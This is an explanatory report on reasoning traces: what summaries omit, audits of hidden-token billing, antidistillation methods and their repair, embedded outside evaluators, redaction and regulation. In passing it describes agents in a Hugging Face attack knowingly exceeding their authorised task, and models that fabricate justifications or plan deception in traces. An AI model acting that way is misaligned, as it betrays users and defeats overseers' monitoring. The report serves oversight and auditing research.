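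Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Even so, Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected the facts in its own favour.

Publishing the traces would not solve this. Outsiders could look for signs, such as a new model mentioning hints less often, but they could not tell whether training on traces had caused the change without seeing what the reward programs received during training.

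Such a check can take little work. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the material that goes into the reward calculation. If an error affected 8 percent of episodes, as it did with Mythos Preview, about eight of the 100 would show it. A sample that size would almost certainly miss an error affecting fewer than one episode in 10,000, like the smaller one at Anthropic. For rare errors, the group suggests automatically changing the trace while leaving everything else the same. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the trace must be affecting it. Redwood Research estimates that one person could set up a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors in a couple of weeks.

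Companies may also have reasons to break the promise deliberately, or to stop using readable traces altogether. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but a developer may fear losing to a competitor that gets the same performance more cheaply without readable reasoning. They recommend that governments start preparing ways to verify compliance now, before any national rule or international agreement depends on them.

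## What do users lose when they get a summary?

Customers who see a summary instead of the raw trace lose much of the detail they would need to find a fault or challenge a decision. They also cannot check most of the text they pay for. Raw traces would solve only some of these problems, because they are too long for most people to read and there is little evidence that seeing them helps people spot wrong answers.

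### How much a summary leaves out

A second model, typically weaker than the first, reads the raw trace and writes the summary. Few people outside the providers have been able to compare the two texts. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces and compared 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with the official summaries, which were about a fifth as long as the traces. One summary kept only the model's remarks about formatting.

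A summary can be much shorter than the trace and still be useful, since a lot of a trace is repetition or filler. But a model writing a summary will tend to keep the reasoning that led to the answer and drop passing assumptions, unresolved doubts and abandoned approaches, which are often where a mistake shows. The summarizing model can also introduce its own errors, and users have no original to check them against.

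Thirty-three comparisons are too few to show how often summaries omit something important. A provider could measure this by planting known errors in raw traces, summarising the traces as usual and counting how many of the errors a reader could still find. If providers published the results, customers would know how much to rely on the summaries.

### Finding where an agent went wrong

Suppose a company's agent searches its accounts for unpaid invoices and reports that there are none. In fact, the search tool returned an empty list because its login had expired. The developer can see the empty list in the log, since the tool runs on the company's own software, but can't see how the model interpreted it. The raw trace might contain the remark "No results. Could be a login problem, but probably everything is paid." The developer would then know to make the agent check its login before trusting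 an empty list. A summary such as "Checking the accounts for unpaid invoices" would omit the possible login problem.

Without the trace, developers may also notice problems later. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that the trace is often the first sign of an autonomous process going astray, and that seeing it can let a developer stop an agent before it does something destructive. This is one developer's opinion, but it has partial support from OpenAI's tests, in which monitors that read raw traces caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only actions. Those tests do not show how much of that advantage a monitor would keep if it read summaries.

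Software can help developers search a model's reasoning for errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that checks each step and traces which later steps depend on it. The tool can work on a summary that contains dozens of steps, though in less detail than on a raw trace. A summary of two or three sentences would give it very little to check.

Developers cannot always recover the reasoning a summary leaves out by asking the model to include it in the answer, because several Claude models may refuse such requests.

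### Contesting a decision

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that models assist lawyers, advise doctors and help people with major life decisions. The person with the most at stake may be a patient or a lawyer's client who never sees the model, rather than the provider's customer.

Suppose a lender uses a closed model to screen loan applications, and the model mistakes an applicant's monthly income for her annual income. The raw trace would contain the wrong figure, but the summary might mention only "weighing income against repayments". An applicant who saw only the summary could say she disagreed with the decision, but she couldn't point to the mistake. The lender couldn't show her the trace, because the model's provider never supplied it in readable form.

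The trace could help her even if it were not a faithful account of the decision. The lender could correct the income and rerun the application several times to see whether the result changed. Without the trace, the lender could still change one detail at a time but would not know which to try first.

A raw trace could also mislead her. If the model's decision was based on her address but the trace never mentioned it, she might argue about her income in her appeal. The lender would be more likely to discover this bias by comparing decisions for many applications that differed only in the address.

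### Paying for text that customers cannot check

If a model writes 20,000 hidden tokens and a 1,000-token answer at the same price per token, about 95 percent of the output bill is for text the customer cannot inspect.

A dishonest provider could overcharge users for hidden reasoning in two ways. It could report more tokens than the model wrote, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls naive inflation. It could also pad the trace with repeated passages or text from related documents, as *CoIn* (2025) describes. Publishing the trace would not prevent padding, because the extra text would be part of the trace, but a reader might notice that it was useless.

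Researchers have proposed ways to check the bill without revealing the trace:

- *CoIn* requires the provider to commit to a record of the tokens that an auditor can verify. The auditor sees numerical representations of tokens instead of the text, and checks both the count and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer.
- *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating how long the reasoning should have been and comparing that with the bill. This could reveal a large overcharge, but small ones would be hard to separate from normal variation.

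*Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a provider could defeat some of these checks. The researchers reused or invented plausible blocks of reasoning, inflating token counts by an average of 1,469 percent without CoIn detecting it. At that rate, 20,000 real tokens would appear on the bill as about 314,000.

*Token Inflation* describes an attack that defeated a statistical check by overreporting some token counts and underreporting others. The net overcount was about 51 percent, even though the full trace was visible. Users can't determine the token count from the text alone because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. The paper concludes that transparency cannot guarantee an accurate audit while the provider controls the evidence.

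These attacks show how a dishonest provider could overcharge, but they are not evidence that any provider does. Panfilov and colleagues found that their recovered traces closely matched the billed token counts, which gives some reassurance because a heavily inflated count would probably not have matched. But they assumed the bills were accurate in order to check the traces, so this was not an independent audit. It also could not rule out padding, which would have appeared in both the traces and the token counts.

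### What the defences cost legitimate developers

The defences that providers introduced in 2026 also affect customers who aren't trying to copy a model. The most disruptive one restricts edits to a conversation's history and tools, because distillers use such edits to extract traces. Developers make the same edits for other reasons. An agent on a long task can accumulate more text than its model can handle, so developers often replace older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. They may also shorten a tool's results or change the available tools partway through the task.

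| Provider | What happens when earlier messages change | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | The API discards the reasoning that follows the change | Add new messages without editing old ones, or use OpenAI's compaction |
| Anthropic, newest models | The API returns an error | Use Anthropic's compaction, or choose to drop the affected reasoning |

When the earlier reasoning is gone, the model has to work things out again. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's documentation warns that this increases token use, cost and waiting time and can make answers worse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, says that dropping reasoning can significantly increase output tokens and recommends doing so only as a temporary measure. Developers therefore have to either pay for some repeated reasoning or rewrite their software.

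Anthropic's rule originally exempted older accounts, but it covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The company expects compaction to be the most common reason developers need to change their software. Developers who switch to Anthropic's own version of compaction depend more on Anthropic and may find it harder to move to another provider. But leaving the history unchanged lets the API reuse earlier processing, which reduces their costs and delays. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, do not have to change anything.

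OpenAI now requires services that give third parties direct access to its models to get its approval in advance, but companies that only build a model into their own app do not need it.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic charges for a blocked request if the safeguard that blocked it has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the burden on legitimate users who are wrongly blocked and billed. The charge for one request may be trivial, but agents make many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1 percent and false alarms occurred at random, an agent that made 100 requests would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful block.

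False alarms are probably not random, because some ordinary engineering work resembles distillation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes a post on the forum Hacker News by an anonymous user who said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trains no models and suspected that the accusation was triggered by its automated tests, which run every time it changes its AI settings.

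KIberblick stresses that nothing in the post is confirmed. The author did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November, so the case is weak evidence about how often Anthropic makes such mistakes. But a company in that position would struggle to prove that it had never trained a model on Claude's answers, and losing access could stop its product from working.

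### Does seeing the reasoning improve people's judgement?

The case for showing users raw traces assumes that people can make good use of them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions were correct. The participants knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve the questions themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

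The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
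| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer. They accepted about the same share of wrong ones, so the trace did not help them catch errors. These results are more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

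The study is too small to rank summaries against raw traces. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the four-point gap in overall accuracy could easily be chance. The increase of nearly 15 points in how often participants accepted right answers is less likely to be chance, though other researchers should repeat the experiment.

Participants probably also read only part of the raw traces. All eight problems were expected to take about 20 minutes, but a single R1 trace of the average length that Zhang and colleagues found on other questions could take well over ten minutes to read. A busy user would also read only part of a trace, but a developer looking for a fault would spend longer or search it with software.

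Participants seemed to benefit even from raw traces they found unhelpful. When they rated a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of answers, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 87 percent of answers, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. A confused trace may be a useful warning, and a second model that turns the trace into a tidy summary could remove it. When participants rated a summary unhelpful, 58 percent of their judgements were correct, which fits this explanation, but the groups are too small to confirm it.

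*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reviews evidence that explanations, even wrong ones, often make an answer seem more reliable, and that wordy explanations can increase trust further. A long trace might therefore increase trust even among people who have barely read it.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) raises another concern, that people may neglect what they know and the model does not. The researchers considered Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning too long for participants, so they had a model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the decision. Participants would not have seen reasons against the decision unless the rewriting model included some anyway. The result is therefore better evidence about summaries that justify an answer than about raw traces.

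For people who only want to know whether to believe an answer, arguments for and against it may work better than a trace or a summary. In the study by Palod and colleagues, overall accuracy was the same with these arguments as with raw traces, and participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the arguments. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. A closed provider could offer similar arguments without showing customers any of the hidden trace.

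## Can a trace be readable to people and useless for training?

Researchers can make a trace less useful for training while keeping most of it readable, but a competitor can restore some of that usefulness. This approach, called antidistillation, is meant to let a provider show customers more than a summary without helping its competitors. It also distorts or removes some of the details that overseers rely on, so a provider that used it would still have to keep unaltered traces for them. That isn't possible with two of the four main methods, which leave no unaltered trace.

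### Choosing words that harm a student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed interfering with the teacher's choice of each token. The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It also makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts that copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen test, such as school maths. Before the teacher writes a token, both versions of the proxy assign a probability to every candidate. Each candidate then gets a harm score:

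harm = [log p(token | worse copy) − log p(token | proxy)] ÷ ε

Here ε is the small size of the shift. A positive score means that the token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at the test. For small changes, training the proxy to write that token also makes it worse at the test, because both effects depend on the same product of two gradients, one for the test loss and one for the token's log-probability. The provider can therefore score the whole vocabulary by running two small models, which takes far less computing than training and testing the proxy on every possible token.

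The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(token | teacher) ÷ τ + λ × harm)

The temperature τ sets how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets how strongly the method favours harmful tokens. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose the teacher is answering the earlier train question. It has written that two hours after 14:50 is 16:50 and is about to add the remaining 35 minutes. The table uses invented numbers, with τ set to 1 and only three possible tokens.

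| Next token | Harm score | Usual probability (%) | Probability with λ = 0.5 (%) | Probability with λ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:25 | −1 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| hmm | 1 | 15 | 26 | 24 |
| 17:15 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 59 |

With λ at 0.5, the calculation for "17:15" is 0.05 × e^1.5, or 0.224. The three results add up to 0.957, so "17:15" has a probability of 23 percent. The correct time is still the most likely choice, and the teacher may detect a slip later. With λ at 1, the teacher will probably write the wrong time.

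Traces published by Savani and colleagues deteriorate similarly. At a setting where the teacher still solved 82 percent of problems, it wrote "1000 minus 95" in one trace, then corrected this to 100 minus 95 and reached the right answer. At a setting where it solved about 71 percent, another trace consisted mostly of the word "fiber" and a false statement that the model's main role was to handle a kind of software request, but the model then solved the problem properly in its answer.

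When the teacher was 70 percent accurate, training on its traces left a student worse than not training on them. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the trade-off at a 40 percent loss of accuracy for the student and a 20 percent loss for the teacher. The teacher's loss is still a serious drawback, because customers would be paying for the less accurate model. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent loss would probably deter a provider.

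### Altering the trace but sparing the answer

Later methods try to avoid that drawback. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. The training rewards correct answers and pushes the reasoning tokens, but not the answer tokens, away from what a proxy student would predict. The strength of the push needs careful tuning, because when the researchers roughly tripled it, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell almost to zero.

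Li and colleagues report large losses for students, but the losses are hard to interpret because the paper describes the comparison student in one place as trained on the ordinary teacher's output and in another as the original model before any such training. If the second description is correct, the altered traces harmed the students, but the losses don't measure how much ordinary traces would have helped.

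*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method that leaves the teacher model unchanged and uses a small second model to rewrite each finished trace. PART makes two changes. The first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which means little to a reader but has a large effect on a student model. Training corrects the student's score for the right token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. A "Hmm" that the student gave a probability of 5 percent therefore produces a correction 19 times as large as a word it gave 95 percent.

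PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. For the train question, a rewritten trace might first state that the traveller arrives at 17:35 and then add up the journey and the walk. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a result before proving it. But a student that imitates this order has to produce "17:35" before writing the steps that would help it find the answer.

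The largest student in the PART experiments, with 32 billion weights, scored 46.9 percent on the 2024 AIME after training on rewritten traces and 54.2 percent after training on the originals. Students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer originals, so collecting more data did not easily make up the difference.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TARS, a method that deletes whole sentences from a finished trace. TARS looks for sentences that the model draws on heavily later in the trace, as measured by the model's internal attention to them. It first deletes those that express uncertainty, make a plan or check earlier work, and it keeps the problem statement and the final answer. Deleting random sentences harmed student models much less, which suggests that the choice of sentences matters.

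The table compares the four methods. The researchers used different models and tests, so the figures do not rank them.

| Method | Student's loss | Cost to the teacher | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | About 40% of its accuracy | About 20% of its accuracy | From small slips to nonsense; in one test, 41% of the text was repetition |
| DOGe | 8 to 39 points, depending on the student and test | Between a loss of 2.4 points and a gain of 2.1 | A judge model called 19 to 31% of traces unnatural |
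| PART | 6 to 12 points, averaged over four tests | No change to answers; about 4% more computing | Most readers found it about as informative as the original |
| TARS | Losses on most maths tests, none on MMLU-Pro | No change to answers | With ten sentences deleted, a judge model's rating fell from 4.62 to 4.05 out of 5 |

Hartman and colleagues' abstract lists MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, among the tests on which TARS hinders distillation, but their detailed results show no loss there. Other alterations can hinder distillation on that exam. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its rewritten traces reduced a student model's score to about 10 percent, close to random guessing. Replacing 30 individual tokens in each trace had little effect.

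The evidence on readability is weaker than that on accuracy. The 31 people in the PART study compared how informative the traces were and clearly preferred the rewritten ones to summaries, but they were not asked to find mistakes. The judge model in the DOGe study rated only 30 samples from each test, and Li and colleagues give no rate for the teacher's ordinary traces. TARS also works better on long traces than on short ones. On simpler maths problems, the same ten deletions lowered the rating from 4.89 to 3.12. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should test the traces' fluency and usability as well as the teacher's accuracy.

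### Can a competitor repair the traces?

Most studies of antidistillation assume a competitor who asks each question once and trains on the responses unchanged. Libon and colleagues tested a slightly more careful competitor, who first deletes repetitive passages from traces made by antidistillation sampling. Deleting these passages requires no knowledge of the defence and no further access to the teacher. At every setting where the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy, students trained on the cleaned traces did much better than the original results had suggested. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against a passive competitor can give auditors and policymakers false assurance.

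Hartman and colleagues let the competitor query the teacher four times per problem, choose the most promising response and remove repetition. Against antidistillation sampling, this clean-up raised a small student's score from 7.9 to as much as 11.0 percent. Against TARS, it did not help, and the best score stayed at about 11.9 percent. The TARS student still finished slightly ahead, but the difference is small enough to be chance, especially as the researchers trained each student only once. They also did not try the obvious remedy for deleted sentences, having another model write replacements.

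A competitor can also keep training the student. Javaheri and colleagues trained two small students on traces from antidistillation sampling, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three maths tests, and the percentages in the first column show how much of its accuracy the teacher lost.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before further training (%) | Qwen, after (%) | Llama, before further training (%) | Llama, after (%) |
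|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Lightly altered (10%) | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Moderately altered (30%) | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Heavily altered (86%) | 13.1 | 34.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Javaheri and colleagues emphasise that light and moderate alterations to the traces made no lasting difference with Qwen. But the unaltered traces added only 0.3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, so there was little lasting benefit for the alterations to remove. Their case is stronger on Minerva, one of the two harder tests, where unaltered traces added 2.5 points and lightly and moderately altered ones added nearly as much.

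The Llama result supports the defence. Unaltered traces gave that student a lasting advantage of 3.6 points, while altered traces left it worse off than no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. That would still hinder a competitor, but paying customers would also be using the worse model.

Neither experiment tested PART, which has a different weakness. Its traces keep nearly all the original information, so a competitor could have another model restore the usual order and put the self-talk back. This should be easier than in the experiments described earlier, where helper models rebuilt useful traces from summaries that contained far less. Ding and colleagues did not test whether PART's traces can be repaired this way. Javaheri and colleagues expect the problem to affect any defence that preserves a trace's meaning, because whatever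 lets a person follow the reasoning also lets a model reconstruct it. Repair takes some effort and computing, so antidistillation may still deter a careless or poorly funded competitor.

### Is an altered trace still evidence?

A trace is useful to overseers because it may show what the model considered, in what order, and with what doubts. Each of the four methods interferes with some of this information.

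- Antidistillation sampling can insert errors and irrelevant statements. A monitor could mistake the false statement about the model's role, in the "fiber" trace, for an attempt to avoid the task.
- DOGe can add doubt. In an example that Li and colleagues count as a success, the defence introduced expressions of uncertainty and unnecessary checks. A reader could not tell whether the model had good reason to be unsure.
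- PART hides the order of events. A model that copied an answer from a hint and then made up a justification would look much like one that worked the answer out, because both traces would begin with the conclusion.
- TARS deletes plans and doubts first. The earlier example of an agent searching for unpaid invoices depended on a remark that the empty result might be a login problem, which is the kind of sentence TARS would remove.

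Plans and doubts were also central to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An investigator reading traces edited by TARS might see each technical step but miss the sentences in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Overseers therefore need the unaltered trace, which exists only with some methods. PART and TARS edit a finished trace, so the provider can keep the original. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe change the tokens as the model writes them, and every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the altered text is the only record of that run. The model really did work from that text, but nobody can reliably separate the model's own reasoning from the effects of the defence. Running the model again without the defence would produce a different trace and perhaps different actions.

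This makes PART and TARS better suited to models that need oversight, particularly agents. A mistake that antidistillation sampling inserts into an agent's reasoning could also lead the agent to take a wrong action, whereas editing a finished trace cannot.

A provider that keeps the original trace still has to keep it secret. It could store the original on its own servers or return it in an encrypted reasoning block alongside the altered version. The customer would get a fuller account than a summary, but the provider would still have to decide who may read the original.

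The provider should also tell customers that it has altered the trace, so that they don't assume the model was confident when its doubts were in fact removed. A label would give little away to competitors, because the alteration can be easy to detect. Ding and colleagues found that counting self-talk words identified 88 percent of PART's traces while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones.

None of the four papers tested whether a monitor could still detect misconduct from edited traces. To test this, researchers could take runs in which they know whether the model cheated and give monitors the original trace, a PART or TARS version, or an ordinary summary. If monitors caught more cheating with the edited traces than with summaries, the edited traces would be better for customers who cannot have the originals.

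## Can outsiders inspect traces that the public cannot see?

A provider that hides its traces, or alters them to hinder copying, can still let chosen outsiders read the originals, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all done. But the companies set the limits of this access and can usually remove confidential evidence from what evaluators publish. The law rarely helps outsiders get access. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to show traces to independent evaluators, but signing it is voluntary, and state laws in California and New York do not mention traces.

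### From early tests to embedded evaluators

Outside testing used to mean trying out a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI described its work with the American and British government institutes and with private evaluators. It had given outside assessors early and final versions of o3, and it did not mention traces. The British institute's later findings about Astra's traces show that government testers can use traces, but they do not show who chose the runs or approved publication.

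METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. METR was assessing the risk that agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. All four companies shared raw traces with METR that they hide from one another, so commercial secrecy does not rule out vetted access.

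In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Access at Anthropic began in October, when six METR employees moved into its offices. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal activity).

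| Arrangement | Does it include raw traces? | Who chooses the material? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Probably, since access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR, within that access | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Yes, explicitly | OpenAI selects the models and evaluations, and decides on requests for more | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions |
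| OpenAI and METR | Probably, through records of training and test runs | METR samples from one large training run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Probably, since Apollo is testing whether traces would reveal subversion | OpenAI selects the models and training records | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
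| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not the focus, which is the models' internal activity | Not stated | Goodfire publishes some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms for outside access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read raw traces from a handful of models and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where the evidence may be incomplete. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

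*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give METR more freedom in one respect, letting it set its own priorities and sample records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. An evaluator that draws its own sample can estimate how common a problem is, whereas a company's selection may omit the worst cases. But an evaluator cannot find problems that arose in one training run by sampling another.

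Limits on outside access have already caused a dispute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo's account is right, the pilot could not support a general conclusion about whether OpenAI's training rewards models for working against their developers.

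### What the power to redact can do

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 shows both the value of vetted access and its weakness. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a confidential version of its report, where it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. Readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic was to the doubling threshold.

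METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then spent eleven weeks making its own estimate, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

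The public can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The public evidence consists largely of benchmark scores. These suggest an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR had further reasons for its conclusion, many of which the public has to take on trust.

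Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The missing material included an analysis of what might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis could help a competitor, but a government would also want to read it before deciding how urgently to act. Even if Anthropic's explanation is sincere, the redactions may leave the public poorly informed.

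METR kept the right to report that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used a table to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore distinguish a weakly supported conclusion from one whose support is secret.

For the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The arrangement with the six embedded staff limits redactions to predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them. If one category covers anything that might help a competitor, Anthropic could still redact about as much.

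The redacted evidence was mostly about research speed, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Redaction could weaken a report about traces more. A company can let an evaluator replace a secret number with a rough range, but a trace's value as evidence often depends on its exact words. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agent's remark that "the user only authorizes target server" lets readers judge for themselves whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules, whereas with a paraphrase they would have to rely on the investigators' judgement.

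OpenAI's agreements contain other restrictions that could keep a finding from the public:

- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a reward program had read traces by mistake, Apollo would need that confirmation or a record of the error. It may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
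- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models planned in its trace to deceive its developers, Transluce's public report would have to leave this out.
- OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay gives the company time to fix a security flaw, but a long one could keep a warning from customers until after a model's release.

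OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

### What the law requires

Legislators have written rules about evaluators, records and incidents, but only the EU's code of practice mentions reasoning traces. The table summarises four texts. For the EU's AI Act, it covers only the duties that apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

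| Text | Outsiders' access | Records | Incident reports | Does it mention traces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts | Technical documentation, including test results | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | Free access for independent evaluators to models on the market | Ten years for model documentation, five for incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
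| California's SB 53 | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Five years for unredacted versions of published documents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No |

Under the code, companies give independent evaluators their most capable released model for studying a given risk, along with its chains of thought if available. They also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. The rule does not cover models that are as safe as one already assessed or models that a company only uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on an internal test, so access to released models might not have revealed their traces.

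The code also says that a company's disclosure policy must not delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office about developments that weaken their safeguards, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. When companies report on a model, they include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looks like but are far too few to find rare misconduct.

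OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they have signed. It lets the Commission request access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. That access could reasonably include raw traces, but the Act does not name them, so a company could dispute it.

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that supply or use such systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants, will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A lender that buys access to a closed model does not control the raw trace, so it could keep all its logs and still have only a summary and an encrypted block.

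California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to outside assessment, but it does not give evaluators a right to see anything. The law also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A trace may be the best evidence of such deception, yet the law does not require developers to keep traces. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same gap.

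### Keeping traces without keeping everyone's secrets

Evaluators need companies to keep traces long enough for someone to notice a problem and investigate it. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, so a company that deleted records after 30 days could have destroyed evidence while the evaluators were still working. Mistakes in training may be discovered much later. OpenAI scanned past runs and found that graders had read traces, which it could not have done without records of those runs.

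At about four bytes per token, an average DeepSeek-R1 trace of 6,100 tokens takes up 24 kilobytes, so 100 million of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to delete traces, and it applies much more strongly to customers' traces than to those from tests.

A provider could therefore keep different traces for different periods:

| Origin of the trace | Reasonable period | Reason |
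|---|---|---|
| Training, tests and the company's own agents | At least six months | Leaves time for an investigation and matches the AI Act's minimum for logs |
| Incidents, and runs that support a published safety claim | Five years | Matches the code's rule for incidents |
| Customers' conversations | As long as the contract allows | Customers may have entrusted the model with other people's data |

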